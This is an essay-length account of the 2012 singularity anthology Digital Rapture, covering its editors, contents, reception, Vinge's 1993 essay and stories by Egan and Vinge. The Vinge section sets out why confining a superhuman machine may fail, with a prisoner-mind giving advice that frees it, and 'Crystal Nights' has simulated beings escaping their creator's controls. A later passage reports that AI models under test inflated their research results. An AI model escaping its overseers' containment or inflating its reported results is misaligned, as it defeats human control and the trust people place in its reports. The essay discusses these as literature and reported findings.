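# Digital Rapture: The Singularity Anthology (2012), edited by James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel

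## The book, its editors' framing and its reception

Two American science fiction writers, James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel, edited *Digital Rapture: The Singularity Anthology* for the San Francisco publisher Tachyon in 2012. It collects fourteen works of fiction and four essays about the technological singularity, the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress and humans can no longer predict what will happen. The term comes from mathematics, where, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, it means a point at which a graphed equation heads towards infinity and stops giving useful results. Physicists predict a singularity at the heart of a black hole. By analogy, computers, artificial intelligence or people who extend their minds with machines would speed up technology until its course became unpredictable. Pawel Frelik, a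 literary scholar who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, dates this use of the word to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published an account of a conversation with John von Neumann. The idea caught on only after 1993, when Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave a talk on it at a NASA-sponsored conference. The anthology includes the text of that talk.

Kelly and Kessel emerged in the 1980s, when critics for a while counted them among the "humanist" science fiction writers, in contrast to the cyberpunks, who wrote about hackers and implants. The Science Fiction Awards Database page *James Patrick Kelly & John Kessel* lists five anthologies they edited for Tachyon between 2006 and 2012, and fairly calls the themes "eccentric". *Feeling Very Strange* (2006) collects slipstream, fiction on the border between realism and the fantastic. *Rewired* (2007) covers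 what came after cyberpunk. *The Secret History of Science Fiction* (2009) puts genre authors alongside Don DeLillo and Margaret Atwood, and *Kafkaesque* (2011) gathers stories inspired by Franz Kafka.

*Digital Rapture* was the fifth anthology Kelly and Kessel edited together, and they had covered its subject before. Eight of its eighteen authors had appeared in one of the four earlier books, five of them in *Rewired*. That book included Charles Stross's "Lobsters", the opening episode of what became his singularity novel *Accelerando* (2005). *Digital Rapture* includes "Nightfall", a later episode of the same novel.

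Tachyon published the book as a 431-page trade paperback priced at $15.95, according to Author Wars' record, which lists Jacob Weisman as series editor and Jill Roberts as project editor. The Book Company's listing gives the publication date as 17 July 2012, while the Publishers Weekly review gives August.

### Contents and design

The editors divided the book into four parts: "The End of the Human Era", "The Posthumans", "Across the Event Horizon" and "The Others". The starting pages below come from FantLab, a Russian database of fantastic literature, and most of the dates for the fiction come from the Science Fiction Awards Database.

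| Part | Selection | Author | First published | Kind | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The Last Question" | Isaac Asimov | *Science Fiction Quarterly*, 1956 | Story | 16 |
| 1 | "The Flesh" | J. D. Bernal | 1929 | Essay | 29 |
| 1 | "Day Million" | Frederik Pohl | *Rogue*, 1966 | Story | 39 |
| 2 | "Thought and Action" | Olaf Stapledon | *Odd John*, 1935 | Novel chapter | 46 |
| 2 | "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Essay | 56 |
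| 2 | "Hive Mind Man" | Rudy Rucker and Eileen Gunn | 2012 | Story | 72 |
| 2 | "Sunken Gardens" | Bruce Sterling | *Omni*, 1984 | Story | 97 |
| 3 | "The Six Epochs" | Ray Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | Essay (book chapter) | 114 |
| 3 | "Crystal Nights" | Greg Egan | *Interzone*, 2008 | Story | 118 |
| 3 | "Firewall" | David D. Levine | *Transhuman*, 2008 | Story | 144 |
| 3 | "The Cookie Monster" | Vernor Vinge | *Analog*, 2003 | Novella | 165 |
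| 3 | "Cracklegrackle" | Justina Robson | *The New Space Opera 2*, 2009 | Story | 217 |
| 4 | "Nightfall" | Charles Stross | *Asimov's*, 2003 | Story | 252 |
| 4 | "Coelacanths" | Robert Reed | *F&SF*, 2002 | Story | 286 |
| 4 | "The Great Awakening" | Rudy Rucker | *Year Million*, 2008 | Essay | 310 |
| 4 | "True Names" | Cory Doctorow and Benjamin Rosenbaum | *Fast Forward 2*, 2008 | Novella | 328 |
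| 4 | "The Server and the Dragon" | Hannu Rajaniemi | *Engineering Infinity*, 2011 | Story | 418 |
| 4 | "The Inevitable Heat Death of the Universe" | Elizabeth Bear | *Subterranean*, 2006 | Story | 427 |

Every selection has a short introduction, and each part groups stories around a single essay. Frelik notes a similar structure in some of Tachyon's other theme anthologies.

Most of the book is fiction, though. The four essays take up about 48 pages, roughly a ninth of the book, and Kurzweil's chapter is only four pages long. The two novellas, "The Cookie Monster" and "True Names", fill 142 pages, about a third of the book, and "True Names" makes up half of the last part. Each part is longer than the one before, with 30, 68, 138 and 181 pages. Nearly all of the older material is in the first half of the book, and most of the stories set furthest from ordinary human life are in the second.

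Klimchynskaya, in *Digital Rapture Is Mind-Expanding Science Fiction At Its Finest*, liked the book a good deal but had trouble telling its four parts apart, except that the selections got denser and more abstract towards the end. (Her review first ran, at greater length, on Blogcritics as *Book Review*.) Frelik partly explained the division by taking the sections to chart the historical contexts of the concept of the singularity.

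The publication dates support his account for the first half of the book but not the second. All four stories older than Vinge's essay are in the first two parts, as is Bernal's 1929 essay. Everything after page 113 dates from 2002 or later, and the order within and between the last two parts is not chronological. For those parts a reader has only the titles to go by, which suggest crossing a threshold and then meeting beings who are no longer us, so Klimchynskaya's puzzlement seems reasonable.

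No story in the book first appeared between 1984 and 2002, a gap that includes the years when Vinge was working out the idea of the singularity. This may be because the important singularity fiction of that time appeared as novels. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), in which altered cells, not computers, remake humanity, and Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The editors did excerpt one novel, Stapledon's *Odd John*. Starburst's reviewer recommended the anthology but found that chapter "a bit lost" without the five before it.

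### The introduction and the title

The editors' introduction, also called "Digital Rapture", is about ten pages long. According to Author Wars, they republished it in the *New York Review of Science Fiction* in October 2012. Reviewers and one academic thesis report only parts of its argument.

In his SFcrowsnest review of the book, G. F. Willmetts says that Kelly and Kessel take their definition from Vinge's essay. As he paraphrases them, the post-human era means either whatever comes next in the chain of evolution or a way around evolution altogether, in which people put their personalities into computers.

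In *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis in English at the University of Arkansas, Stephens (2015) describes possible routes to superhuman intelligence, citing pages 7 and 8 of the anthology at the end of the passage. Engineers might build machines or networks that "wake up". People might join themselves to computers, which Vinge calls intelligence amplification, and become superhumanly intelligent without anyone solving the problem of artificial intelligence. Or biologists might learn to manipulate the human genome well enough to lengthen lives and raise intelligence, and here Stephens warns of eugenics and its history. Because he gives a single citation for all this, it is not certain how much of the moral worry is the editors' and how much is his own.

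In their introduction, the editors complain that talk about singularity stories quickly turns into "a debate about the nature and plausibility of the Singularity". Frelik, a reviewer who quotes only this sentence of the introduction directly, thinks they are certainly right, and that few subjects in science fiction send readers so quickly to the ideas behind the fiction and the state of real research. The editors were shrewd to raise the problem at the start of the book, because readers who think the singularity is nonsense have a ready excuse to skip the stories, and those who think it is imminent may judge them as forecasts.

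Kelly's own position is clearer from a later column in *The Story Doctor Is (In)* about another writer's story (Kelly, 2016). By then he found Vinge's timetable "a bit optimistic", but he called the singularity a touchstone controversy of the genre. In his account, writers who believe in it had built a thriving subgenre on it, while many of those who doubt it felt they had to explain why it was missing from their futures. This claim about science fiction holds whether or not the forecast does, and it helps explain why two editors who may not believe in the singularity would compile an anthology about it.

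The title plays on an older joke. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, a character dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Protestants believe that in the Rapture, near the end of the world, God will take the faithful bodily up to heaven. The joke is that people who think of themselves as secular and scientific have reinvented salvation, with believers carried off into computers and everybody else left behind. According to Stephens, critics took up the phrase, and so did writers of singularity fiction themselves. Doctorow and Stross adapted it for the title of their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, which came out in the same year as the anthology and which Frelik reviewed alongside it.

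Kelly and Kessel's title adapts MacLeod's description of the singularity as the Rapture for nerds. Leaving out the nerds removes most of the mockery, so the title can be read seriously. Frelik sees the word "Rapture" as a symptom of a real division in the fiction, because MacLeod meant it ironically but many of the stories do treat the singularity as an event on the scale of the Last Judgement. Tachyon Publications advertised the book by asking whether readers should expect an "ecstatic merging of machine and mind" or an instant apocalypse.

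The same advertisement mistakenly promises a journey to the far future of H. G. Wells and names his last book, *Mind at the End of Its Tether*, but the anthology contains nothing by Wells. An early description that survives on Goodreads also lists Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, who is not in the book either. Both were probably in an earlier plan for the anthology, and the copy was not updated when the plan changed. If so, the editors once considered a darker essay, since Wells wrote his in despair at humanity's prospects.

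### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked *Digital Rapture*. The warmest reviews, at least among those Tachyon chose to reprint, treat the book as an introduction to the subject. The science magazine *Cosmos* called it a "definitive primer", and Book View Cafe thought its strength was in putting theorists alongside fiction writers.

Publishers Weekly was more barbed than the publisher's extract suggests. Tachyon quotes the end of the review, about "compelling and controversial stories". Just before that, the reviewer credits Kelly and Kessel with treating "even the most inane ideas" respectfully, and repeats a remark of Stross's that likens the singularity to a turd that Vinge had left in the punchbowl of science fiction. The compliment is to the editors' manners more than to their topic. (The review counts nineteen stories and essays, as does Starburst's, presumably by including the introduction.)

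Willmetts had the most substantial complaints. He would have put Vinge's essay first, so that newcomers knew what everyone was talking about, and he kept turning to the copyright page to find out when each piece was written. Vinge's essay starts on page 56, after Asimov, Bernal, Pohl and Stapledon. The introduction already explains the term from Vinge's essay, so the delay does little harm to anyone who starts at the beginning. It may even help readers see the older writers as having their own concerns rather than as forerunners of Vinge.

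Willmetts's other, more serious objection is that nobody in the book argues against Vinge. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in a line that Tachyon quotes, praises the whole series of anthologies for surveying disputed territory "with balance and care", but Willmetts did not find this book balanced. He has a case about the essays. Bernal was writing in 1929, too early to take a side, Vinge and Kurzweil are the singularity's two best-known advocates, and no computer scientist or philosopher argues that it will not happen.

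But the doubters in this field tend to write fiction. Stross, who made the punchbowl remark, has a story in the book, and Stephens reads his *Accelerando* as taking Kurzweil's hopes to an alarming conclusion, in which humanity's machine descendants take the inner planets apart for computing power. Stephens also reads *Postsingular* (2007), a novel by the fourth essayist, Rucker, as a satire on singularity thinking. These works object to the idea that the singularity would be good for us, or that it would be the end of the story. Willmetts seems to have wanted an argument that the singularity is impossible, but that would have started the debate that the editors say crowds out discussion of the stories. They may have left such an argument out on purpose, but its absence is still a gap in a book that several reviewers recommended as a primer.

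Frelik called the anthology "a very solid collection". He thought the editors had largely succeeded in showing the whole range of what writers do with the idea. He found no story out of place in quality, though he doubted whether two of them were really about the singularity. He wished the editors had included Greg Bear's "The Judgment Engine" and guessed that money or logistics had kept it out. *Starburst*'s reviewer considered "Day Million", the shortest story, one of the strongest. Karen Burnham also reviewed the anthology in the September 2012 issue of *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine.

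*Digital Rapture* came fifteenth for best anthology in the 2013 Locus Awards ranking reproduced by the Czech database Legie, behind two other Tachyon anthologies, one on steampunk and one of epic fantasy. The awards are a readers' poll, and the magazine publishes a long ranking in each category. Fantastic Fiction's page *Digital Rapture* lists the book as a nominee, but only the top five count as finalists. *The Rapture of the Nerds* came eighth among the science fiction novels, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's page *Locus Awards 2013*.

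Frelik also wrote that a thematic anthology on the singularity was long overdue. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Jack Dann and Gardner Dozois, two of the most prolific anthologists in science fiction, had edited *Beyond Singularity* for Ace Books in 2005, seven years earlier. Worlds Without End's page *Beyond Singularity* lists fourteen stories, the same number as in *Digital Rapture*, about futures in which technical and genetic breakthroughs have made humanity obsolete. They include Reed's "Coelacanths", two stories by Stross (one written with Doctorow) and one by Egan. Kelly contributed "Barry Westphall Crashes the Singularity", so at least one of the editors of *Digital Rapture* knew the earlier book. He and Kessel had already reprinted two other stories from it, by Michael Swanwick and Christopher Rowe, in *Rewired*.

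Frelik's remark is easier to defend if it refers to an anthology that documents the idea as well as illustrating it. *Beyond Singularity* has no nonfiction apart from a preface, and all its stories date from 1997 or later except one by Brian Aldiss from 1960. Readers could not learn from it what Vinge had argued, or that in 1929 a British scientist was already speculating about replacing the human body. Kelly and Kessel added this material, which takes up about a ninth of their pages.

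They seem to be the reason the book is still used. The singularity entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, last updated in February 2023, ends by referring readers to *Digital Rapture* for fiction and nonfiction by several of the authors it discusses, and specifically mentions Vinge's essay. Its further reading list has only four items: two editions of Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and this anthology. The entry does not mention *Beyond Singularity*.

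## Vinge's essay and the three other essays

Vernor Vinge gave his talk in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after that "the human era will be ended". By then Vinge had been using the word "singularity" for about a decade. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he traced it to a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. He explained the idea by saying that Mark Twain, brought to the present by a time machine, would understand the modern world within a day or two. Nobody could explain it to a goldfish, however, and humans would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity.

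### Four routes and a window of dates

Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, people closely joined to computers, and biologically improved brains. He takes the number of routes as one more reason to expect the Singularity. That argument is weaker than it looks, because he also says that every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, so most of them could fail together if hardware stopped improving.

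Vinge also bases his dates on hardware. Computers had improved so steadily for decades that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge does not show how he got those years, but they are close to an estimate he mentions later. At an August 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). A hopeful minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could leave the machines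 of 1992 short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common version of Moore's law, closing a gap of a thousand takes fifteen years and closing a gap of ten billion takes fifty, which would put parity in 2042. Vinge's window therefore depends on a guess about neurons that nobody could check at the time. It also leaves little time to develop the software, although he expected the programming to be the tricky part and thought self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

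### The runaway and the opaque wall

Vinge quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann, in which ever faster progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge thinks von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind, which Vinge considers insufficient. Without superhuman minds, he says, there would just be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Bruce Sterling, whose "Sunken Gardens" is also in the anthology, said in a 2004 talk on the singularity that this sounded like a good description of the present. According to the Long Now Foundation (2004), Sterling treated the singularity in that talk as both a genuine threat and a fantasy worth "cruel dismemberment".

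The mechanism comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it, and he thought it would probably arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge accepts that the explosion would happen but argues that such a machine would not be docile, and would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or robins.

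Whether this process runs away depends on how much faster each redesign is than the last, which Vinge does not estimate. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years. An unlimited number of machine generations would fit into those four years, which is close to a singularity in the mathematical sense. But if the problems get harder as fast as the designers get cleverer, every redesign takes two years and growth is steady. If the problems get harder faster than that, progress slows.

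Vinge writes only that there "seems no reason why" progress would not produce even more intelligent minds in even less time. The closest he comes to evidence is an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads, and machines would run such trials faster still. This is a good reason to expect one large jump, but not to expect later jumps to get easier.

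Vinge suggests that writers of hard science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real technology, were the first to feel the effects. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Olaf Stapledon could put his superhuman minds millions of years away, but these writers found that their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to posthumans, as only galactic ones had before.

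The reasoning is the same as with the goldfish. To work out everything a much cleverer mind would do, an author would have to be as clever as that mind. This is convincing about the details of the mind's thinking but less so about everything else. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Writers of stories set after the singularity likewise need something they can predict without knowing the details.

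### Competition, confinement and fast dogs

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge writes. He argues that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning one only ensures somebody else gets it first.

This argument is in tension with his reply to Good, because a machine that is nobody's tool gives little advantage to whoever builds it. The argument still works if every earlier step brings an advantage and the competitors do not see, or do not believe, that the last step is different. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on shortsightedness as well as competition, and governments that really were in deadly fear would have a shared reason to stop. Vinge asserts that they would fail, without considering any case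 in which states have jointly limited a dangerous technology.

Vinge is equally doubtful that superhuman machines could be contained. K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could keep such machines behind physical barriers or rules and use their results safely. Vinge calls confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asks readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. He thinks rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would work no better. Any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and competition would favour those.

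Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is human-like but runs faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through about 114 years in one hour of outside time, and would wait nearly four months for its keeper to finish a ten-second sentence. Vinge guesses that it would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the mind.

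Strong superhumanity would be a higher kind of mind, though Vinge admits that he cannot say precisely what it would be like. He uses a dog's mind to show the limits of speed. With the same speed-up, it would get through a thousand years in under nine hours without gaining any human insight, because more time does not help a mind with things it cannot grasp.

Vinge complains that most speculation about superintelligence concerns the weak kind, as does his own story in the anthology, "The Cookie Monster". His argument against confinement relies only on speed, but his argument for a runaway also has to explain how fast human-level minds would produce better ones. A dog that thought faster would never design a human. Human-level minds may well be better placed than dogs to improve on themselves, but Vinge takes this for granted, saying that once a machine equals a human there is "little doubt"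 that a more intelligent one will follow shortly.

### Intelligence amplification, and the best case

Vinge thinks the posthuman era could be "pretty bad", and that extinction may not be the worst possibility. Larger minds might use human-level ones as components. Some of these components would do only signal processing, and others would be so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital. He contrasts this with a rule he remembered from Good, the "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He could not find where Good had written it, and he asks for help in his notes. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the shorter version of the essay he published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, omits the rule.

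Vinge thinks people have some influence over how the change begins, and he discusses intelligence amplification in this context. He expects it to be much easier than building a separate artificial mind, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He also thinks it is already happening without its developers noticing. He says that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

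Vinge's suggested projects range from modest ones, such as software for running better meetings, to alarming ones, such as experiments that give developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He also suggests treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool, building links into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov tried such a partnership in a 1998 match, and for some years a person with a program could beat either alone, but chess programs are now so strong that the human partner adds little. If the same happens in other fields, amplifying human intelligence may be only a stage before machines work alone.

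Vinge had hoped to show that this path was safer, but he admits that he could not. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans are also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind made from scratch might be kinder.

So Vinge asks what would happen if everything went well. People would become their own successors, be kind to those who stayed behind, and live as long as they liked. But after a few thousand years, a mind would be more like a tape loop than a person unless it grew, and if it grew, it would eventually have little sympathy with the person it started as. It might also copy parts of itself, merge with others, and expand or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Vinge admits that, from one angle, this looks a lot like his worst case.

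He answers that the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only thin connections between them. This is a serious point about a world of merging minds, where it may be unclear who has harmed whom, but it does not help with extinction, which fits the old frame. Vinge finishes with the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea that God is what mind becomes once it has grown past our comprehension, so the religious note in the anthology's title also appears in its central essay.

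### What would count against Vinge, and where his forecast stands

Vinge was better than most forecasters at saying how he might be wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued against thinking machines. Vinge says that if they are right, or if neurons are as powerful as the pessimists at the workshop suspected, we might never see a singularity. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and computers would be very powerful but never become conscious.

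Vinge developed this further in a talk fourteen years later. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which ever larger software projects collapse, demand for better chips disappears, and Moore's law fails without reaching any physical limit. In this scenario, old nerds in care homes in 2040 ask plaintively where the singularity is. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. One of his warning signs partly appeared when processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept improving performance by running many calculations at once, which turned out to suit neural networks.

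In December 2026 Vinge's window has four years left, and his forecast looks much better than it did when the anthology came out. AI now does a large share of the work on making better AI. In September the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated in over 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Its competitor OpenAI followed in November with *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the figure for March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by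 Task* (2026). AI is doing less well at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human advance in training that the models had never seen. The better one achieved 15% of the gain, and both inflated their results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though progress has been exceptionally fast. So Good's loop has started but still involves people, and for now much of the work looks like the human and machine teams of Vinge's intelligence amplification.

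### Bernal, Kurzweil and Rucker

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer still in his twenties, published "The Flesh" in 1929 as a chapter of *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. Bernal complains that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites that use most of the energy in his food and also need exercise. He proposes replacing them, and then the rest of the body except the brain, but his essay includes no thinking machine. People would live in ordinary bodies for 60 to 120 years, as a sort of larval stage. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with fluid, and connect it to whatever senses and tools it needed, including organs for detecting radio waves and X-rays.

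In Bernal's essay, connected brains could share thoughts and form compound minds. A single brain might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, but the compound would be practically immortal, replacing its members as they died and keeping their memories. This closely resembles the merging egos that Vinge described 64 years later. Like Vinge, Bernal reaches a limit to what he can foresee. At the end he imagines humanity dissolving into atoms that communicate by radiation, and perhaps finally into light, and says that what comes after is out of sight.

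In "The Six Epochs" (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil fits the singularity into a history of the universe. He treats evolution as a sequence of systems for storing and processing information, each built using the one before. Information is stored first in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in the patterns of brains, then in the designs of technology. He places the singularity in the fifth epoch, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads until it saturates the matter and energy of the universe.

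This makes the singularity look like the next step in a sequence, which is most of the essay's appeal and its main weakness. Kurzweil chose the milestones in hindsight, from a human point of view, and four epochs do not prove that a fifth must follow. His dates rest on separate arguments about exponential growth in computing. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

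Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, wrote "The Great Awakening" for *Year Million* (2008), a collection of essays on the far future. Unlike Kurzweil, who has intelligence spreading into dumb matter, Rucker argues that a stone or a stream already carries out enormously complicated computations just by existing, so nobody needs to grind up planets for computronium. He predicts that ordinary objects will eventually become aware and that people will be able to communicate with them.

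Willmetts, who had asked for a sceptic in the book, took this calmly. He thought many of Rucker's predictions would come true in less than an eighth of the time, and noted that teleporting by visualising the destination was already in A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels. Rucker's essay is the least argued of the four, since complicated motion in a stone does little to show that the stone has a point of view. Yet Vinge came close to the same idea. One of the paths to the singularity he described to Lightspeed is a "Digital Gaia", in which all the world's embedded microprocessors join up until reality itself wakes. Rucker's version does not depend on microprocessors. Vinge found the prospect the most alien of all and "in some ways the most nervous-making", while Rucker looks forward to it.

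The four writers disagree about what causes the transformation. Vinge attributes it to the creation of a mind greater than ours, by whichever route succeeds first. Bernal attributes it to people deliberately rebuilding themselves, Kurzweil to a trend as old as the universe, and Rucker to a capacity that matter has always had.

The essays differ just as much on speed. In 1993 Vinge asked what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event. He later called a quick transition a hard takeoff and one lasting years a soft takeoff, and his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs. Bernal gives no date and describes a gradual change. Rucker was writing for a book about the next million years.

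Rucker is the most reassuring about whether humans survive as themselves, because his people keep their bodies while their surroundings change. Bernal keeps only the brain. In a later chapter, which the anthology does not include, he suggests that unaltered humans might live on in a zoo managed so well that they never realize they are in one. Kurzweil thinks merging with our machines will make us more fully ourselves.

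Vinge shares Kurzweil's enthusiasm for long life, and told Lightspeed that living a thousand years would do human nature a great deal of good. His doubts are about much longer lives, which a mind could fill only by growing. A five-year-old and the adult she becomes still share interests, but Vinge also compared himself with the zygote, or fertilised cell, he grew from. He was sure that he understood his zygote as well as it had ever understood itself, and that it would not understand him very well.

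## Stories about making and becoming new minds

The essays are mostly about what greater minds would do to us, while the stories in the second and third parts are more about what people would do to the new minds, or do to become them. In most of these stories, the change benefits some characters and harms others. The characters harmed are software in Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" and Vernor Vinge's "The Cookie Monster", the two stories from these parts that Starburst's reviewer picked out as highlights.

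### "Crystal Nights" and the duties of a maker

*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) begins with Daniel Cliff interviewing Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation, for a job. Cliff made his first billion from a social network for children aged three and under. He has secretly bought a way of making optical processors that are far faster than any other computer. Each one is a crystal five centimetres square and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. He wants Dehghani to use one to create a conscious mind.

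Dehghani tells him that speed won't help, because AI is a maze and she lacks insight. Cliff proposes to evolve a mind instead of designing one. She is appalled, because evolution works by failure and death, and he would be making huge numbers of sentient creatures suffer. He says that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering, and asks whether she isn't grateful to exist despite what her ancestors went through. She is, but she replies that nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and that humans could not have come into existence any other way. Cliff then appeals to competition, as Vinge does in his essay: if he doesn't do it, someone with worse intentions will. She asks how his project would stop that person. He can only say that whoever gets there first will be unstoppable. She goes home, and he hires Lucien Crace, who made his name with a website that finds medical excuses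 for eating badly.

Cliff and Crace's simulated world, Sapphire, contains crab-like creatures called Phites. Phites can see and rearrange the beads that make up their bodies, so they can copy each other's anatomy. When a group looks promising, Cliff and Crace erase all the others, ten million Phites in one case, and let the survivors repopulate the planet. To push the creatures towards language, they blight the crops and put new food just out of reach. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers making starvation quicker, but Crace points out that this would shorten the period when the Phites are most motivated.

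Then the Phites begin to talk. Cliff looks through an alphabetical list of their topics and finds that the only entry under G is grief. He immediately abolishes death. But the crystal has no room for a growing population of immortals, so he also abolishes birth, and couples keep trying to sculpt children out of beads, which never come alive. Software that Crace names the Thought Police stops their laments from spreading and promotes mathematics. Cliff ends the famines but keeps the Phites hungry enough to innovate. Eventually they learn to improve their own brains, and his linguists cannot decipher their new language. He needs an informant, so he appears to a Phite called Primo and explains that he made the world.

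Primo makes the best argument in the story when Cliff says he had to stop the births because there was no room. Primo replies that Cliff could have stopped time in Sapphire until he had a bigger computer, and that if nobody could build one in his lifetime, his grandchildren could have taken over. Cliff says he needs the Phites to build it, because he is mortal and a war is coming. But he has already frozen Sapphire twice, allowing eighteen months for his staff to write the Thought Police and then six months for the linguists. A pause doesn't harm the Phites, so they go hungry and childless only to meet Cliff's deadline.

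To get his bigger computer, Cliff has to let the Phites study real physics. He puts a monolith on Sapphire's moon that operates a laboratory bench in his basement, and within a day they catch up with human particle physics. The Thought Police would stop them from copying themselves out through the data link, so they create a small separate universe and pull the crystals they are running on into it. The heat burns sixty per cent of Cliff's body. The Phites escape by doing the research Cliff wanted from them, much like the fast-thinking prisoner in Vinge's essay.

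One of the critics in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of reviews, compared Cliff with Frankenstein and cheered for the creatures. But Frankenstein's great failing is that he abandons what he has made, and Cliff never leaves the Phites alone. Egan seems to suggest that a maker has duties even before there is a conscious being to owe them to. Once Cliff believes the Phites are conscious, he makes real sacrifices for them, including selling his company. But he is also the one who judges whether they are conscious, and he has strong reasons to put off that judgment. By the time the word "grief" convinces him, the Phites are mourning children, parents and friends he could have saved.

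Egan makes Cliff vain, which makes him easier to judge than a humbler maker with the same crystal would be. In hospital, Cliff concludes only that Primo betrayed him, and he is soon daydreaming about a private universe and the workers he will need there. Dehghani's approach is more patient and decent. Her robots play with blocks beside human infants and learn languages from adult volunteers, but the project has not produced a conscious mind when we last hear of it. We also never learn whether the Phites survive.

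Willmetts wanted someone in the anthology to argue against the singularity, and Crace comes close. As he resigns, he mocks the idea of "überdorks" fighting to turn the moon into computronium, matter rebuilt to do as much computing as possible. He expects that once private universes cost about as much as private islands, nobody will bother to fight over this one.

### "The Cookie Monster" and the perfect first day

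Vinge tells his story from the prisoners' side. It won a Hugo award for best novella, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. Dixie Mae Leigh is on her first day in customer support at LotsaTech, a giant company with a campus in the hills above Los Angeles. She never finished college and used to flip burgers, and she thinks this is the best job she has ever had. Then she gets an obscene email that mentions a childhood secret, the tree house she set on fire. The email also includes a line about 999 being 666 upside down, and she can see Building 0999 from the window. She marches off to find the sender, and Victor, a smug journalism student, goes with her.

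Graduate students in Building 0999 are spending the day marking exams. The date there is 15 June, a week earlier than Dixie Mae thought. One of the students, Ellen Garcia, guesses that someone has drugged the support staff and given them false memories of a week's training. The sender's address includes the number 925, so the three of them try Building 0925. The analysts there, one of whom is also Ellen Garcia, are examining internet traffic for the National Security Agency and believe it is August.

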